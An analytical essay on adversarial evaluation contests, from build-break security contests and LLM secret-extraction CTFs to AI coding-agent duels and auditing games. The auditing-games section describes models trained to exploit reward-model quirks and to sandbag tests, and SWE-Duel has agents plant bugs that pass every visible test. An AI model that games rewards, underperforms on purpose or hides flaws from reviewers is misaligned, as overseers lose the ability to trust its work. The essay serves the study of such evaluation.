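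Papelo's fact-checking program, one of four carried over from the previous year's contest, had the best resilience, 37.3%. Its FEVER score on ordinary claims was 57.4%, the second-lowest of the eight. DOMLIN scored highest on ordinary claims, with 68.5%, and came third on resilience, with 35.8%. The top three resilience scores were close enough that a different set of breakers might have changed their order.

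Only one team, CUNLP, submitted a repaired program. Its resilience rose from 32.9% to 36.6%, and its ordinary score rose slightly too. CUNLP had also been a breaker, and it based its repairs on its own attacks. The resilience test included those attacks, so some of the gain may come from preparing for them.

The strict FEVER score also affects what counts as a flaw. TMLab rewrote some Wikipedia sentences using words borrowed from other texts. On nine valid claims of this kind, the programs gave the right label 43% of the time but never with the right evidence, so they scored zero. That is a complete failure for a journalist who needs to see the evidence, but a much smaller one for someone who only wants the verdict.

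### AI assistants, and the cost of refusing

A language model that refuses every request is very hard to attack. Contests between attackers and defenders of AI assistants therefore also have to measure how useful the defended assistants are.

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a contest in which defenders tried to stop a language model from revealing a secret and attackers tried to extract it. Teams could enter one defence for each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and could also attack. A team scored zero against its own defences, so it could not earn points by entering a weak one and beating it. To make up for these zeros, the organisers dropped every attacker's two worst results, which removed only the zeros for teams with two defences but removed real results for teams with none.

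Defenders were ranked by the better of their two defences. If several defences remained unbroken, the organisers could consider simplicity and usefulness when awarding the prizes.

Amazon's contest for university teams included usefulness in the main score. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) reports that five of the ten selected teams built AI coding assistants, and the other five built automated systems that tried to get the assistants to do something harmful or produce insecure code. The two sides met in multi-turn conversations over a series of tournaments. Four teams from each side reached the finals, according to Czech Technical University's *Team AlquistCoder advances to the finals of Amazon Nova AI Challenge*.

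Amazon Science's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* outlines the scoring, which balanced security, the diversity of the attacks and the assistants' ability to write working code. Including diversity limits the reward for repeating one successful attack with small variations, so it partly serves the same purpose as merging duplicates in BIBIFI. Human experts and a program that scans code for known kinds of flaw identified harmful responses.

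The human experts seem to have made a large difference. *RedTWIZ* (2025), by an attacking team from Nova University Lisbon, reports that in the first tournament the scanning tool scored the team's attacks at 10.8%, but their final success rate was 27.83%. In the second, the figures were 28.7% and 34.93%. If the organisers had used only the tool, the team's improvement would have looked much larger than it did in the final scores.

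In the third tournament the team's success rate fell to 12.29%, though it had kept refining its system. *RedTWIZ* attributes the drop to defenders adapting to attacks they had already seen, which is plausible. But both sides changed between tournaments, so the figure alone can't show whether the defences got better or the new attacks were worse. The organisers could separate the two by running the old attacks against the new assistants and the new attacks against the old ones.

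The defenders' rankings also changed from round to round. The Czech team, AlquistCoder, won the last round before the finals but finished second to PurpCorn-PLAN, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Among the attackers, PurCL, from Purdue University, finished first and RedTWIZ second. The two winning teams received $250,000 each, and the two runners-up received $100,000 each.

The 2026 edition moved from single pieces of code to AI agents that develop whole web applications. It is again a tournament with five teams on each side, according to Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge*.

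This time usefulness counts for both sides. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* says that defenders' ranking depends on security and on how much their assistants improve at writing software. Attacking teams also have to build simulated harmless users, who ask the assistants for ordinary applications. The teams earn points for how useful those applications are and how human the simulated users seem.

This effectively adds columns of harmless requests to the attack-by-defence table. An assistant that refuses anything suspicious would do well in the attack columns but badly in the new ones. Requiring simulated users to seem human probably discourages attackers from writing requests that no real customer would make. But the attackers now have two conflicting jobs, since their simulated users should get good results from the same assistants that their attacks are meant to defeat.

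In contests on detecting AI-written text, the equivalent of a refusal is a false alarm, which means labelling human writing as AI. In 2025 and 2026, PAN, which organises contests in text analysis, ran a joint task with ELOQUENT, which organises tests of language models. PAN's participants built detectors, and ELOQUENT's produced text meant to pass as human. One of PAN's usual measures, C@1, lets a detector leave hard cases unanswered and gives it partial credit for each, equal to the share of all the texts it got right. Suppose a detector gets 70 of 100 texts right and 20 wrong, and leaves ten unanswered. It scores 70 + 10 × 0.7 = 77 points, while guessing on those ten would bring it to about 75. Another PAN measure counts a false alarm more heavily than a missed AI text.

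### The table replayed in rounds

The oldest of these formats is the live attack-defence contest, a form of capture-the-flag in which teams attack each other's copies of a faulty system while patching their own. According to *To Play or Not to Play* (Schneider, Neef and Koch, 2026), each copy runs about eight programs, and a team's repairs must not stop them working. In each round, which lasts a few minutes, the organisers place new flags in every program, so a team has to automate its attacks and run them against all its rivals again. A contest usually lasts about eight hours.

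Every round has a cell for each combination of attacker, defender and program. The largest such contest in 2006 had about 25 teams. With eight programs, that gives 25 × 24 × 8 = 4,800 cells a round, while 300 teams would give over 700,000. Schneider and colleagues report that several hundred teams is now normal, because organisers can rent the computers they need. But simpler contests in which teams solve separate puzzles now outnumber live ones, partly because they cost less to run.

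AI agents have begun to win capture-the-flag contests, mostly puzzle-based ones. Schneider and colleagues, who have run a student team in Berlin for 20 years, worry that whoever spends the most on AI will win. If so, the scores would measure teams' budgets as much as their skill.

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams only defend, each protecting an identical copy of a small company's network. *CTF for education* (Lyu, Dotson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a volunteer red team attacks the networks while an automatic system checks that each team's services are still running. This check works much like a penalty for refusing, because a team that disconnected everything would be safe from attack but would fail the check. But people choose the attacks, so different teams may face different ones, and the table of attacks against defences may have gaps.

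DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to 2016, was a live contest without human players. As *ATLANTIS* describes it, autonomous systems found, exploited and repaired flaws in simplified programs. Seven systems met in the final in August 2016. In each round, a system's score for each program was

availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ranged from 0 to 100 and fell if a repair broke some of the program's functions, slowed it down, or made it use more memory. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the system's copy in that round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation was 1 + x/6, where x was how many of the six rivals' copies the system exploited.

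Security was scored by the worst case, since one successful attack halved the score and further ones made no difference. Evaluation was an average over the defences. Because the three numbers were multiplied together, a system whose own program had stopped working earned nothing for attacking the same flaw in others.

| Invented situation | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
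| Original program, no successful attack | 100 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| Original program, a rival exploits it | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Repaired program, 10% lost to slowness | 90 | 2 | 1 | 180 |
| Same repair, and the system exploits three rivals | 90 | 2 | 1.5 | 270 |

Installing a repair also took the program offline for a round, and it scored nothing during that round. If a rival is already exploiting the original program, the repair in the third row earns 0 + 180 + 180 = 360 points over three rounds, compared with 300 for doing nothing. If no rival has found the flaw, doing nothing earns 600. A system that discovered a flaw in its own program could therefore score more by leaving the flaw unrepaired until a rival seemed to have found it.

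## Contests in which one side plants the flaw and the other looks for it

Organisers who plant the flaws themselves, unlike BIBIFI's, can count the flaws that teams miss. If the organisers hide 20 flaws in a program and a team reports 15 of them, they can study the other five to see why the team missed them.

Planting flaws also lets a program merge duplicate reports, as the script in Git-based CTF does. A person still has to examine any report that matches no planted flaw, because it may be a false alarm or a real flaw that the organisers didn't know about. The contest also needs some targets with no planted flaw, because a team that reports a flaw in every target will never miss one.

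### How SWE-Duel makes a task

SWE-Duel, the contest between AI coding agents that Minn and colleagues ran in the summer of 2026, had 11 participants. Each was a language model paired with a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and runs its commands, so the same model with two harnesses counted as two participants. They worked on 15 open-source projects in five groups of programming languages. For each project, every participant had to write one task for the others, in three steps:

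1. The red agent chooses a part of the project and writes a new feature, a specification and a set of feature tests. The feature has to pass those tests and the project's existing ones.
2. A fresh session of the same agent, which sees only the specification and the new code, changes the feature so that it contains a bug. It also writes tests that expose the bug, and these stay sealed. They have to pass on the clean version and fail on the altered one, while every test that a reviewer can see still passes.
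3. A third session gets exactly what opponents will get, which is the project, the specification, the altered code and the feature tests. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. The task enters the contest only if this session returns code that passes all three sets of tests.

One task used a library that checks login tokens. The new feature let a programmer list pieces of information, such as "permission", that every token must contain. The bug appeared only if the programmer also asked for the complete token back, because the function then returned before it reached the new check. None of the visible tests caught this. The sealed test makes a token with a role but no permission, asks for the complete token back and expects an error. A blue agent solved the task by moving the check earlier in the function.

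An agent had five attempts to write each task. If all five failed, its opponents won without playing. Minn and colleagues count these wins because they consider writing a valid task one of the skills the contest measures.

The blue agent reviews the change as if an outside contributor had sent it. It may edit the code, rewrite the feature or leave everything alone. It wins only if the result passes all three sets of tests, with no partial credit. In a match, each participant reviews the other's 15 tasks, for 30 turns in total. Each of ten participants played all the others, and an eleventh, Gemini 3.1 Pro, joined later for five matches, bringing the total to 50 matches and 1,500 turns.

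### The best solver and the best author

In 281 of the 1,500 turns, the red agent had no task to offer, so blue won automatically. Blue agents repaired the bug in 1,037 of the other 1,219 turns, or 85.1%. They left it in place in 158 turns and broke the feature or something else in the project in 24.

Minn and colleagues report two success rates for their best solver, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex harness. In 150 turns as blue, it won 30 automatically and repaired 118 of the other 120 bugs. Its success rate was 98.3% without the automatic wins and 98.7% with them. The lower figure is the better measure of how well it finds bugs.

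The table gives results for six of the participants, excluding automatic wins. The last column comes from a separate test in which one agent tried every task.

| Participant | Tasks written, of 15 | Bugs repaired as blue | Turns won as red | Fixed solver's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 13 | 98.3% | 13.1% | 1 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mini-swe-agent | 15 | 85.7% | 27.3% | 4 of 15 |
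| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 15 | 83.9% | 7.3% | 1 of 15 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, mini-swe-agent | 13 | 88.3% | 17.9% | 0 of 13 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, mini-swe-agent | 7 | 75.6% | 14.3% | 1 of 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, mini-swe-agent | 10 | 61.8% | 4.2% | 0 of 10 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was an average solver but the best author of bugs. Its bugs defeated opponents about twice as often as those of GPT-5.5, but only when it used mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness. With Claude Code, the harness made by its developer, Anthropic, it won 7.3% of its turns as red. The results therefore depend on the harness as well as the model.

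Minn and colleagues fit their final ranking to the results of whole matches, and GPT-5.5 with Codex came first and Opus with mini-swe-agent second. When they rank by single turns and leave out the automatic wins, Opus falls to fifth and Nemotron 3 Ultra rises from ninth to third. Nemotron wrote only seven valid tasks, and nine of its ten wins as red came from one of them.

That task concerned a library that protects websites against forged requests. The new feature let a site's owner list addresses that skip the protection. An entry such as "/webhook/" could cover that address and everything beneath it, or only what is beneath it. The sealed test required the first reading. A comment in the code also described the first, but the visible tests supported the second. Nine of the ten blue agents lost. Eight of those nine had examined the faulty condition, and five reported the mismatch as a mistake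 in the documentation. Minn and colleagues consider the bug genuine. Even so, most of these agents lost because they misjudged what the program should do, and the score doesn't distinguish this from failing to notice anything.

### Checking the referee

An agent's success as red depends partly on which opponents it meets. Minn and colleagues therefore had one mid-ranking participant, GLM-5.2 with mini-swe-agent, try all 134 tasks, and it failed on 15. Opus with mini-swe-agent was still the strongest author, but Kimi's win rate dropped from 17.9% to zero. They suggest that Kimi's earlier wins came from a few weak defenders. That may be right, but Kimi wrote only 13 tasks, and a solver with a 17.9% chance of failing each one would still solve all 13 about 8% of the time.

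The sealed tests can be wrong too, because the red agent writes them. Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 of the 158 turns in which blue failed only the sealed tests. In 45, the blue agent had left the bug in place. In three, it had made a valid repair that the test rejected, and two were unclear. The three wrong rejections came from two tasks in which the test required one particular error type or option. If 6% of all 158 losses were wrong rejections, the same share as in the sample, correcting them would raise blue's success rate from 85.1% to only about 86%.

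This audit covered only losses, so it can't show how many of the 1,037 winning repairs were bad. In Zhang and colleagues' study of the AI Cyber Challenge, experts read 53 patches from Claude Code that had passed every automatic check and judged 20 of them wrong. Some stopped the crash without correcting its cause, and others changed what the program did in ways that no test covered. SWE-Duel's bugs are smaller and its sealed tests target them directly, so its rate of false wins is probably lower, but nobody has measured it.

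SWE-Duel also can't measure false alarms, since every change that a blue agent reviews contains a bug. An agent that treats all code as suspect and rewrites much of it isn't penalized unless it breaks a test. A human team might find such an agent tiresome as a reviewer of ordinary contributions.

### No bug harder than its author can find

The blind repair in step 3 keeps impossible tasks out of the contest. Without it, a red agent could win by hiding a bug that no reviewer could reasonably be expected to notice, or by writing a sealed test that demands something the specification never mentions. But the repair also prevents an agent from entering a bug that it can't find itself. Minn and colleagues accept this limit in order to know that each task has a solution.

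The limit isn't strict, because an agent may find a bug on one run and miss it on the next. If an agent writes bugs that it can repair only one time in five, five attempts will get such a bug past the blind repair and into the contest about two times in three (1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%). Minn and colleagues checked how often this kind of luck had mattered by repeating the blind repair three times on 44 of the tasks. The agents repaired their own bugs all three times in 35 tasks and twice in eight. In the remaining task, Opus never repaired the bug it had written.

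Most tasks in the contest are therefore ones that their authors can solve reliably, so the 98.3% is the success rate on bugs that at least one current agent has already found without a hint. The contest hardly ever includes bugs that no current agent can find, and those would matter most to somebody deciding whether to trust an AI reviewer.

The limit may also make the contest less informative over time. If the leading agents become equally good at finding bugs, each will be able to solve whatever the others can solve, and blue will win nearly every turn. Minn and colleagues propose telling the session in step 3 that a bug exists, or even what type it is. The contest could then include bugs that an agent can repair once it knows to look but wouldn't notice otherwise.

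There is some evidence that tasks get harder as the models writing them improve. Minn and colleagues had three versions of one model, GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, write tasks for the same projects, then gave all the tasks to one outside solver, DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek failed on one of 12 tasks by the oldest version, none of 13 by the next and six of 14 by the newest. The jump came with one version of one model family, so it doesn't establish a steady trend.

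### Models with a planted objective

In an auditing game, a red team trains an AI model to have a hidden property, and a blue team investigates the model to find out what the property is, or whether there is one.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. They first taught it about supposed quirks in how these programs grade, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others it had not been trained to exploit. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three could examine its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three uncovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it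 failed.

Only one team had less access, so the result can't separate the effect of access from that of skill. But an auditor without the developer's cooperation would be in the fourth team's position. All four teams also investigated the same model, so the game didn't measure how often an auditor would "find" a hidden objective in a model that had none.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the red team prepared five models. Some of them sandbagged under certain conditions, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and the others didn't sandbag. The blue team could study the models' answers, look at their internal activity or train them further, but it couldn't reliably tell which models were sandbagging.

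Further training did bring the sandbaggers back to full performance after a single correct demonstration of the task. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a blue team that took improvement as proof of sandbagging would have made false accusations. This is a serious problem for an auditor who has to say whether a model was hiding something, but it hardly matters to a developer who only wants to know what the model can do, because the training reveals its full ability either way.

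*AuditBench* (2026) replaces the human investigators with an AI agent and the single target with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't reveal when asked. This lets researchers give the agent different tools and compare how often it succeeds. Some tools that did well in separate tests helped the agent little. Tools that look inside a model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that need only the model's answers. How hard a planted behaviour was to discover also depended on how the researchers had trained it in, so a success rate from one auditing game may not hold for another.

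### The AI Cyber Challenge

In the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers plant the flaws and all the contestants look for them. According to Zhang and colleagues, the final had 63 flaws, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java programs, in widely used open-source projects. The organisers wrote most of them by hand, modelled on earlier flaws that programmers had repaired. They didn't reuse the earlier flaws because the repairs might have been in language models' training data. A few of the 63 were real flaws that turned up while the organisers were preparing the contest.

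Some challenges required a system to search a whole project, and others only a set of recent changes. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help.

| | Planted flaws | Found by at least one team | Patched by at least one team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal, August 2024 | 59 | 22 (37%) | 15 (25%) |
| Final, August 2025 | 63 | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) |

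The figures for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), and the semifinal counts come from the slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 that teams found.

DARPA first announced a total of 70 planted flaws and later corrected it to 63. If the total had been 70, the teams would have found 77% of the flaws and patched 61%. Organisers who plant every flaw themselves can still miscount them, and they also have to decide what counts as one flaw. Five of the 63 were the same mistake at five places in one long function of the program shadowsocks. Several teams' tools for removing duplicates merged the five, and some patches repaired all of them together. By BIBIFI's test, in which one fix means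 one flaw, the five were arguably a single flaw.

### What a wrong answer cost

The contest also penalised false alarms. For each challenge, the organisers multiplied a team's points by a factor that depended on the share of its submissions that were correct. At 90% the loss was negligible, at 50% it was 6%, and at 40% it was 13%. These figures fit the formula

factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the correct share. On this formula, a team with 20% of its submissions correct would lose 41% of its points for that challenge. The curve lets a team take some risks at almost no cost but makes a flood of guesses expensive. CodeHawks' cut-off at 85% invalid reports is much more abrupt.

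Theori, a company with teams in the United States and South Korea, lost second place because of this rule. Before penalties it had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits, a New York security company, had 220.0. Fewer than a third of Theori's patches were correct, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. Theori lost 16.3 points to penalties and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. The second prize was $3 million and the third was $1.5 million.

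In the semifinal, teams could earn points only for patching flaws that they had proved themselves, which disadvantaged systems that were good at repairs but poor at searching. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the proofs from all the teams. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), written just before the results, notes that one team's proof could defeat another team's patch and lower that team's accuracy. This rule brought a little of the build-and-break format into a contest that otherwise had no breakers.

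The organisers also sent the teams 13 reports in the format that code-scanning tools use. Eight described real vulnerabilities and five were false alarms. Three teams confirmed a report mainly when it matched a proof they already had, and they had no way to declare a report invalid. One of them, Team Atlanta, wrongly confirmed two of the five false alarms. Two other teams asked a language model to judge every report, and got ten and nine of the 13 right. Judging every report makes it possible to reject the invalid ones, but it also leads to more mistakes.

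### Why the winner won

Team Atlanta, a group from universities and Samsung Research, won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom belonged to Team Atlanta, attribute most of the gap to whether a system kept running.

Trail of Bits and Theori did well early, then stopped gaining points partway through. Zhang and colleagues think the likely trigger was one challenge based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. Its compiled files take up about a terabyte, enough to fill the disk of a system that doesn't delete old files. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for proving flaws but earned only 14.2 points for patches, because the code that submitted them had an error. Even the winner silently failed on every challenge from one Java project. These explanations are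 partly guesses, since the teams chose which of their records to send to the organisers.

Zhang and colleagues had a list of the planted flaws, so they could check whether the missed ones were simply too hard. After the contest, they ran ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, on the programs that contained the planted flaws, and it found 34 of the 63. They also gave the proofs to two general-purpose patching agents, which correctly repaired 31 and 33. They concluded that a system that applied these standard methods reliably would have finished in the top three. However, they ran each method by itself in laboratory conditions, while the teams had to run everything together for six days and found that difficult.

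Some misses had small, avoidable causes. One flaw, for example, made a program crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times, but some teams' systems ran theirs once, saw no crash and threw away valid proofs. In an ordinary contest, such flaws would have stayed hidden, and nobody would have known that the systems had found them.

The scores are therefore a poor guide to which team had the best techniques for finding flaws. Zhang and colleagues say a low score could mean weak methods, an outage or a bad strategy, and that they couldn't tell which. The list of planted flaws is more useful than the ranking because it shows which flaws a standard method could find and which no method could. For example, at least one of the two general-purpose agents repaired nine flaws that all seven systems left unpatched.

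### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

All of these figures are for flaws planted on purpose. The usual objection is that planted flaws differ from the ones programmers leave by accident, so skill at finding them may be a poor measure of skill at finding accidental flaws.

The AI Cyber Challenge gives some support to the objection. At least three of its planted flaws were backdoors marked with the word "flag", as in a capture-the-flag puzzle, and a system could repair them by deleting them. A system could also have guessed from the length of a change alone whether to expect a planted flaw, because changes that contained planted flaws ran from 163 to 1,407 lines, while those without any ran from about 3,200 lines to more than a million. Zhang and colleagues don't report that any system did this, and organisers could easily prevent it by planting flaws in changes of every size.

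The contest also allows a direct comparison of planted and real flaws, because the systems found both in the same projects. DARPA counted 18 real flaws in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. The teams had patched 12 of those 25 (48%), compared with 80% of the planted flaws they found. DARPA reports that success rates on planted flaws were similar in C and Java, but according to the slides, the teams patched real flaws only in Java.

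Real flaws may be harder to repair, or planted ones may be easier because their author had a neat repair in mind. But the numbers are small, and the real flaws include only those that some system found. Nobody knows how many others there were, so the success rate for finding real flaws can't be calculated.

SWE-Duel's bugs are artificial in other ways. Each sits inside a new feature, in a fairly small project that Minn and colleagues chose partly because its tests run quickly. They warn against taking the mix of bug types, which reflects what the agents chose to write, as the mix in human software. They also compare their method with BugPilot, which collects the mistakes coding agents make by accident while adding features. Those bugs are more natural, but BugPilot keeps a bug only if it breaks an existing test, so anyone who runs the tests will see that something is wrong. Reviewers are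 needed for the bugs that pass every test, and accidental examples of these are much harder to collect because nobody has noticed them yet.

The objection also depends on what the contest is meant to represent. An open-source project that accepts code from strangers may receive a change whose author has deliberately hidden a flaw and made sure the tests pass. For that project, SWE-Duel's bugs are close to the real threat, and accidental mistakes would be a less realistic test. The 27.3% of turns that Opus won as red is a warning to such a project about relying on AI reviewers alone, though Minn and colleagues caution that it isn't a rate of successful attacks on software in use. The figure means much less for a company worried about its own programmers' slips.

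This problem is harder in auditing games. The red team knows what objective it planted in the model and how, so it can check whether the blue team found it. But auditors worry about objectives that would arise during ordinary training without anyone intending them. Researchers have few confirmed examples of these, so they can't yet say whether an investigator who finds planted objectives would also find unintended ones.

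## Which flaws breakers find and which they leave alone

Breakers have about two weeks and can look wherever they like. Most will go for the flaws that earn the most points for the time they take, so a serious flaw that takes days to prove may survive the whole contest. The split rule, which divides a flaw's points equally among its finders, should push some breakers towards harder flaws.

### Points per hour

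Suppose an easy flaw takes 2 hours to find and prove, a hard one takes 20, and each is worth 100 points. A breaker who is the only one to find either flaw earns 50 points an hour from the easy one and 5 from the hard one. If N breakers find the easy flaw, each earns 50/N points an hour, so the hard flaw pays better only when N is above 10. In general, the hard flaw pays better when

N > (points for easy ÷ points for hard) × (hours for hard ÷ hours for easy).

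The table keeps the easy flaw at 100 points and 2 hours and varies the hard one.

| Hard flaw | Points per hour | Finders of the easy flaw needed before the hard one pays better |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points, 100 hours | 1 | 51 |
| 100 points, 20 hours | 5 | 11 |
| 100 points, 10 hours | 10 | 6 |
| 400 points, 20 hours | 20 | 3 |
| 1,000 points, 20 hours | 50 | 2 |

Secure Log had 61 programs and 65 breaking teams. Suppose every program had one easy flaw and one hard flaw, as in the second row, and every team had 40 hours. Teams would keep taking easy flaws until about ten teams shared each one, which would use 61 × 10 × 2 = 1,220 of the 2,600 hours available. The other 1,380 hours would be enough to find 69 hard flaws, slightly more than one per program. In theory, the split rule spreads breakers over nearly all the flaws, and the organisers don't need to know which ones are hard.

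But the organisers can merge duplicates only if the builder submits a fix. If the chance of a fix is f, the easy flaw earns an average of 100 × (1 − f + f/N) points. In Secure Log, fixes covered 23% of the accepted breaks. At that rate, the easy flaw earns at least 77 points, or about 38 an hour, however many teams find it. The hard flaw could match that only if builders fixed more than 90% of the flaws. Teams couldn't have known the 23% in advance, but the live scores counted every accepted break in full, so nothing they saw during the break phase would have encouraged them to look for harder flaws.

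Breakers also have to search before they know whether there is anything to find. If only half of the programs have a hard flaw, searching for one earns 2.5 points an hour on average, and more than 20 teams would have to share each easy flaw before searching for hard ones became worthwhile.

Reusing an attack raises the points a breaker earns per hour. If a breaker needs 20 hours to develop an attack and one more hour to adapt it to each of nine other programs, the ten flaws earn 1,000 points in 29 hours, or about 34 an hour. A difficult attack is therefore worth developing if many builders are likely to have made the same mistake. Breakers have the least reason to look for a hard flaw that only one builder could have made, because the whole search earns points for a single flaw.

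### Bug bounties and the size of the crowd

Companies have a similar problem with bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) uses an economic model to examine whether a company should plant a bug of its own to attract more searchers.

In the model, each researcher has a private cost of searching, such as the time it takes to read the code. Anyone who searches finds each bug with a fixed probability, q. If several people find the same bug, the company gives the prize to one of them at random, which on average pays each of them the same as an equal split. Each researcher searches only if their expected prize money exceeds their cost, and it falls as more people search.

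In one of their examples, converted here to dollars, two researchers each have a search cost that is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The software has a 50% chance of containing a bug, and each researcher who searches has a 50% chance of finding it if it exists. The bug is worth $2,000 to the company, which can offer up to $500 in prizes. If it offers all $500 for the real bug, a researcher will search only if their cost is below $121.

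The company can do better by planting a second bug that every searcher is certain to find and moving about a third of the prize money to it. Researchers then search if doing so costs them less than $222. If the real bug exists, the chance that somebody finds it rises from 12% to 21%. The company's expected gain after paying the prizes rises from $88 to $111. Gersbach and colleagues prove that one planted bug is always enough. In this example, planting a bug helps only if the budget is below about $940, because with a larger budget the prize for the real bug would attract enough searchers on its own.

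They also consider open contests in which the number of potential entrants grows without limit. If even the ablest person has some minimum cost of searching, the expected number of searchers approaches a fixed value, κ. The chance that somebody finds an existing bug is then 1 − e^(−qκ), where q is each searcher's chance of finding it. With five searchers on average, a bug is found 92% of the time if q is 50%, but less than 10% of the time if q is 2%. Inviting more people doesn't change this unless the prizes also rise. For hard flaws, the model suggests that what breakers can earn matters more than how many there are, whereas the BIBIFI organisers expected a large enough pool of breakers to give good coverage.

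Unlike the searchers in the model, who choose only whether to search, breakers also choose what to search for. If a planted flaw is easy to recognise, a breaker can find it, collect the points and move on to the next program without looking at anything else. Planting a flaw helps only if searching for it leads breakers through code that might contain real flaws.

There is some evidence that bug hunters move on quickly. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers. Within one programme, a researcher's total reward after k bugs grew roughly as k^1.40, but the frequency with which researchers reached a k-th bug fell as k^−1.85. The product, their measure of expected payoff, falls as k^−0.45, so at ten bugs it is about a third of its value at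 one. Across all the programmes together, it rises slightly, as k^0.19. A researcher therefore does better by finding a few bugs in each of many programmes than by staying with one.

New programmes also drew researchers away from old ones. In Maillart and colleagues' simplest regression, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to each existing programme. They had no data on the hours researchers spent, so their results are consistent with the points-per-hour model but do not test it directly.

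Maillart and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the falling returns. Each researcher brings particular skills and habits of thought, finds the bugs these can reveal, and then gets stuck. If that is right, a higher reward won't help someone who has already found all the bugs they can, and the organisers need somebody new. They recommend directing newly enrolled researchers to older programmes.

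Organisers who do want to use money or points can offer more for hard flaws. If six breakers share the easy flaw described above, each earns about 8 points an hour, so nobody will look for a hard flaw that earns 5 points an hour. Raising the hard flaw's reward to 200 points would bring it to 10 an hour, and one of the six should switch, even though the hard flaw may do no more damage than the easy one. *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) reports that Kleinberg and Oren reached a similar conclusion about scientific credit, that a research community may have to over-reward its key problems to get them solved.

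But the organisers have to know which flaws are hard before anybody has looked for them. Audit contests avoid this problem by cutting the reward more steeply when several people find the same flaw. Under Code4rena's formula, which uses a factor of 0.85, the hard flaw at 100 points becomes the better choice when six people find the easy one, instead of eleven. BIBIFI's organisers could adopt such a formula, but they would still need fixes to identify which breaks were duplicates.

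### What breakers missed in 94 programs

Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, checked how much the BIBIFI breakers had missed. They took 94 of the 142 qualifying programs from four contests, keeping the same proportions of each task and of programs with many, few or no breaks. They examined the 866 exploits that breakers had submitted against these programs, and two researchers also read each program for security flaws that nobody had exploited.

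The researchers counted 182 distinct security flaws, including 42 that they had found themselves. (Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020) also say, in a shorter account titled *Build It, Break It, Fix It Contests*, that the 182 include flaws nobody had identified during the contests.) Breakers therefore exploited about 140 of the 182, or 77%, with roughly six exploits per flaw. The true share is probably lower, since the researchers must have missed some flaws too and claim only to have identified the majority.

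The researchers sorted the flaws into three types. In a simple mistake, the builder chose a sound protection and understood it, but made an error in the code. For example, one ATM program tried to block replayed messages by checking each message's number against a list of used numbers, but never added any numbers to the list. In a missing protection, the builder didn't try to protect against the attack. In a misunderstood protection, the builder tried but chose a poor method or used a good one wrongly.

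| | Simple mistake | Missing protection | Misunderstood protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct flaws | 39 | 72 | 71 |
| Programs with at least one, of 94 | 20 | 47 | 53 |
| Flaws rated hard to exploit | 0 | 22 (31%) | about 28 (39%) |
| Flaws that exposed all the targeted data | 20 (51%) | 44 (61%) | 50 (70%) |

Rivals exploited 38 of the 39 simple mistakes (97%), but only 71% of the other two types taken together. Simple mistakes were also the rarest type, while the other flaws, which came from not understanding security, were much more common. If anything, those flaws also did more damage, though the differences in the last row aren't statistically significant. BIBIFI breakers earned 100 points for an exploit whether it exposed all of the data or part of it, so the scoring gave them no reason to look for the more damaging flaws.

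Votipka and colleagues rated how hard each flaw was to discover and to exploit. For discovery, they asked whether an attacker could notice the flaw just by running the program, would have to read the source code, or would need a deep understanding of the methods involved. For exploitation, they asked whether the attack took one step, a few steps, many steps, or many steps that worked only some of the time. The researchers agreed closely on these ratings, but they could see the breakers' exploits, which may have made some flaws look easier than they were.

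Votipka and colleagues rated flaws from misunderstood protections as hard to find significantly more often than flaws from missing ones. Yet breakers exploited the two types at similar rates, and the researchers suggest that careful reading of the source code can make up for the difference in how hard they are to find. Reading the code doesn't remove the difficulty of exploitation, because a breaker who understands a flaw still has to prove it.

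The most common flaw that breakers left alone was a fixed value where the program needed an unpredictable one. The sample had 26 of these, and breakers exploited only 12. They also missed three of the five weak encryption methods and one of the two encryption methods that builders had invented themselves. These three kinds of flaw account for 18 of the 42 that breakers missed.

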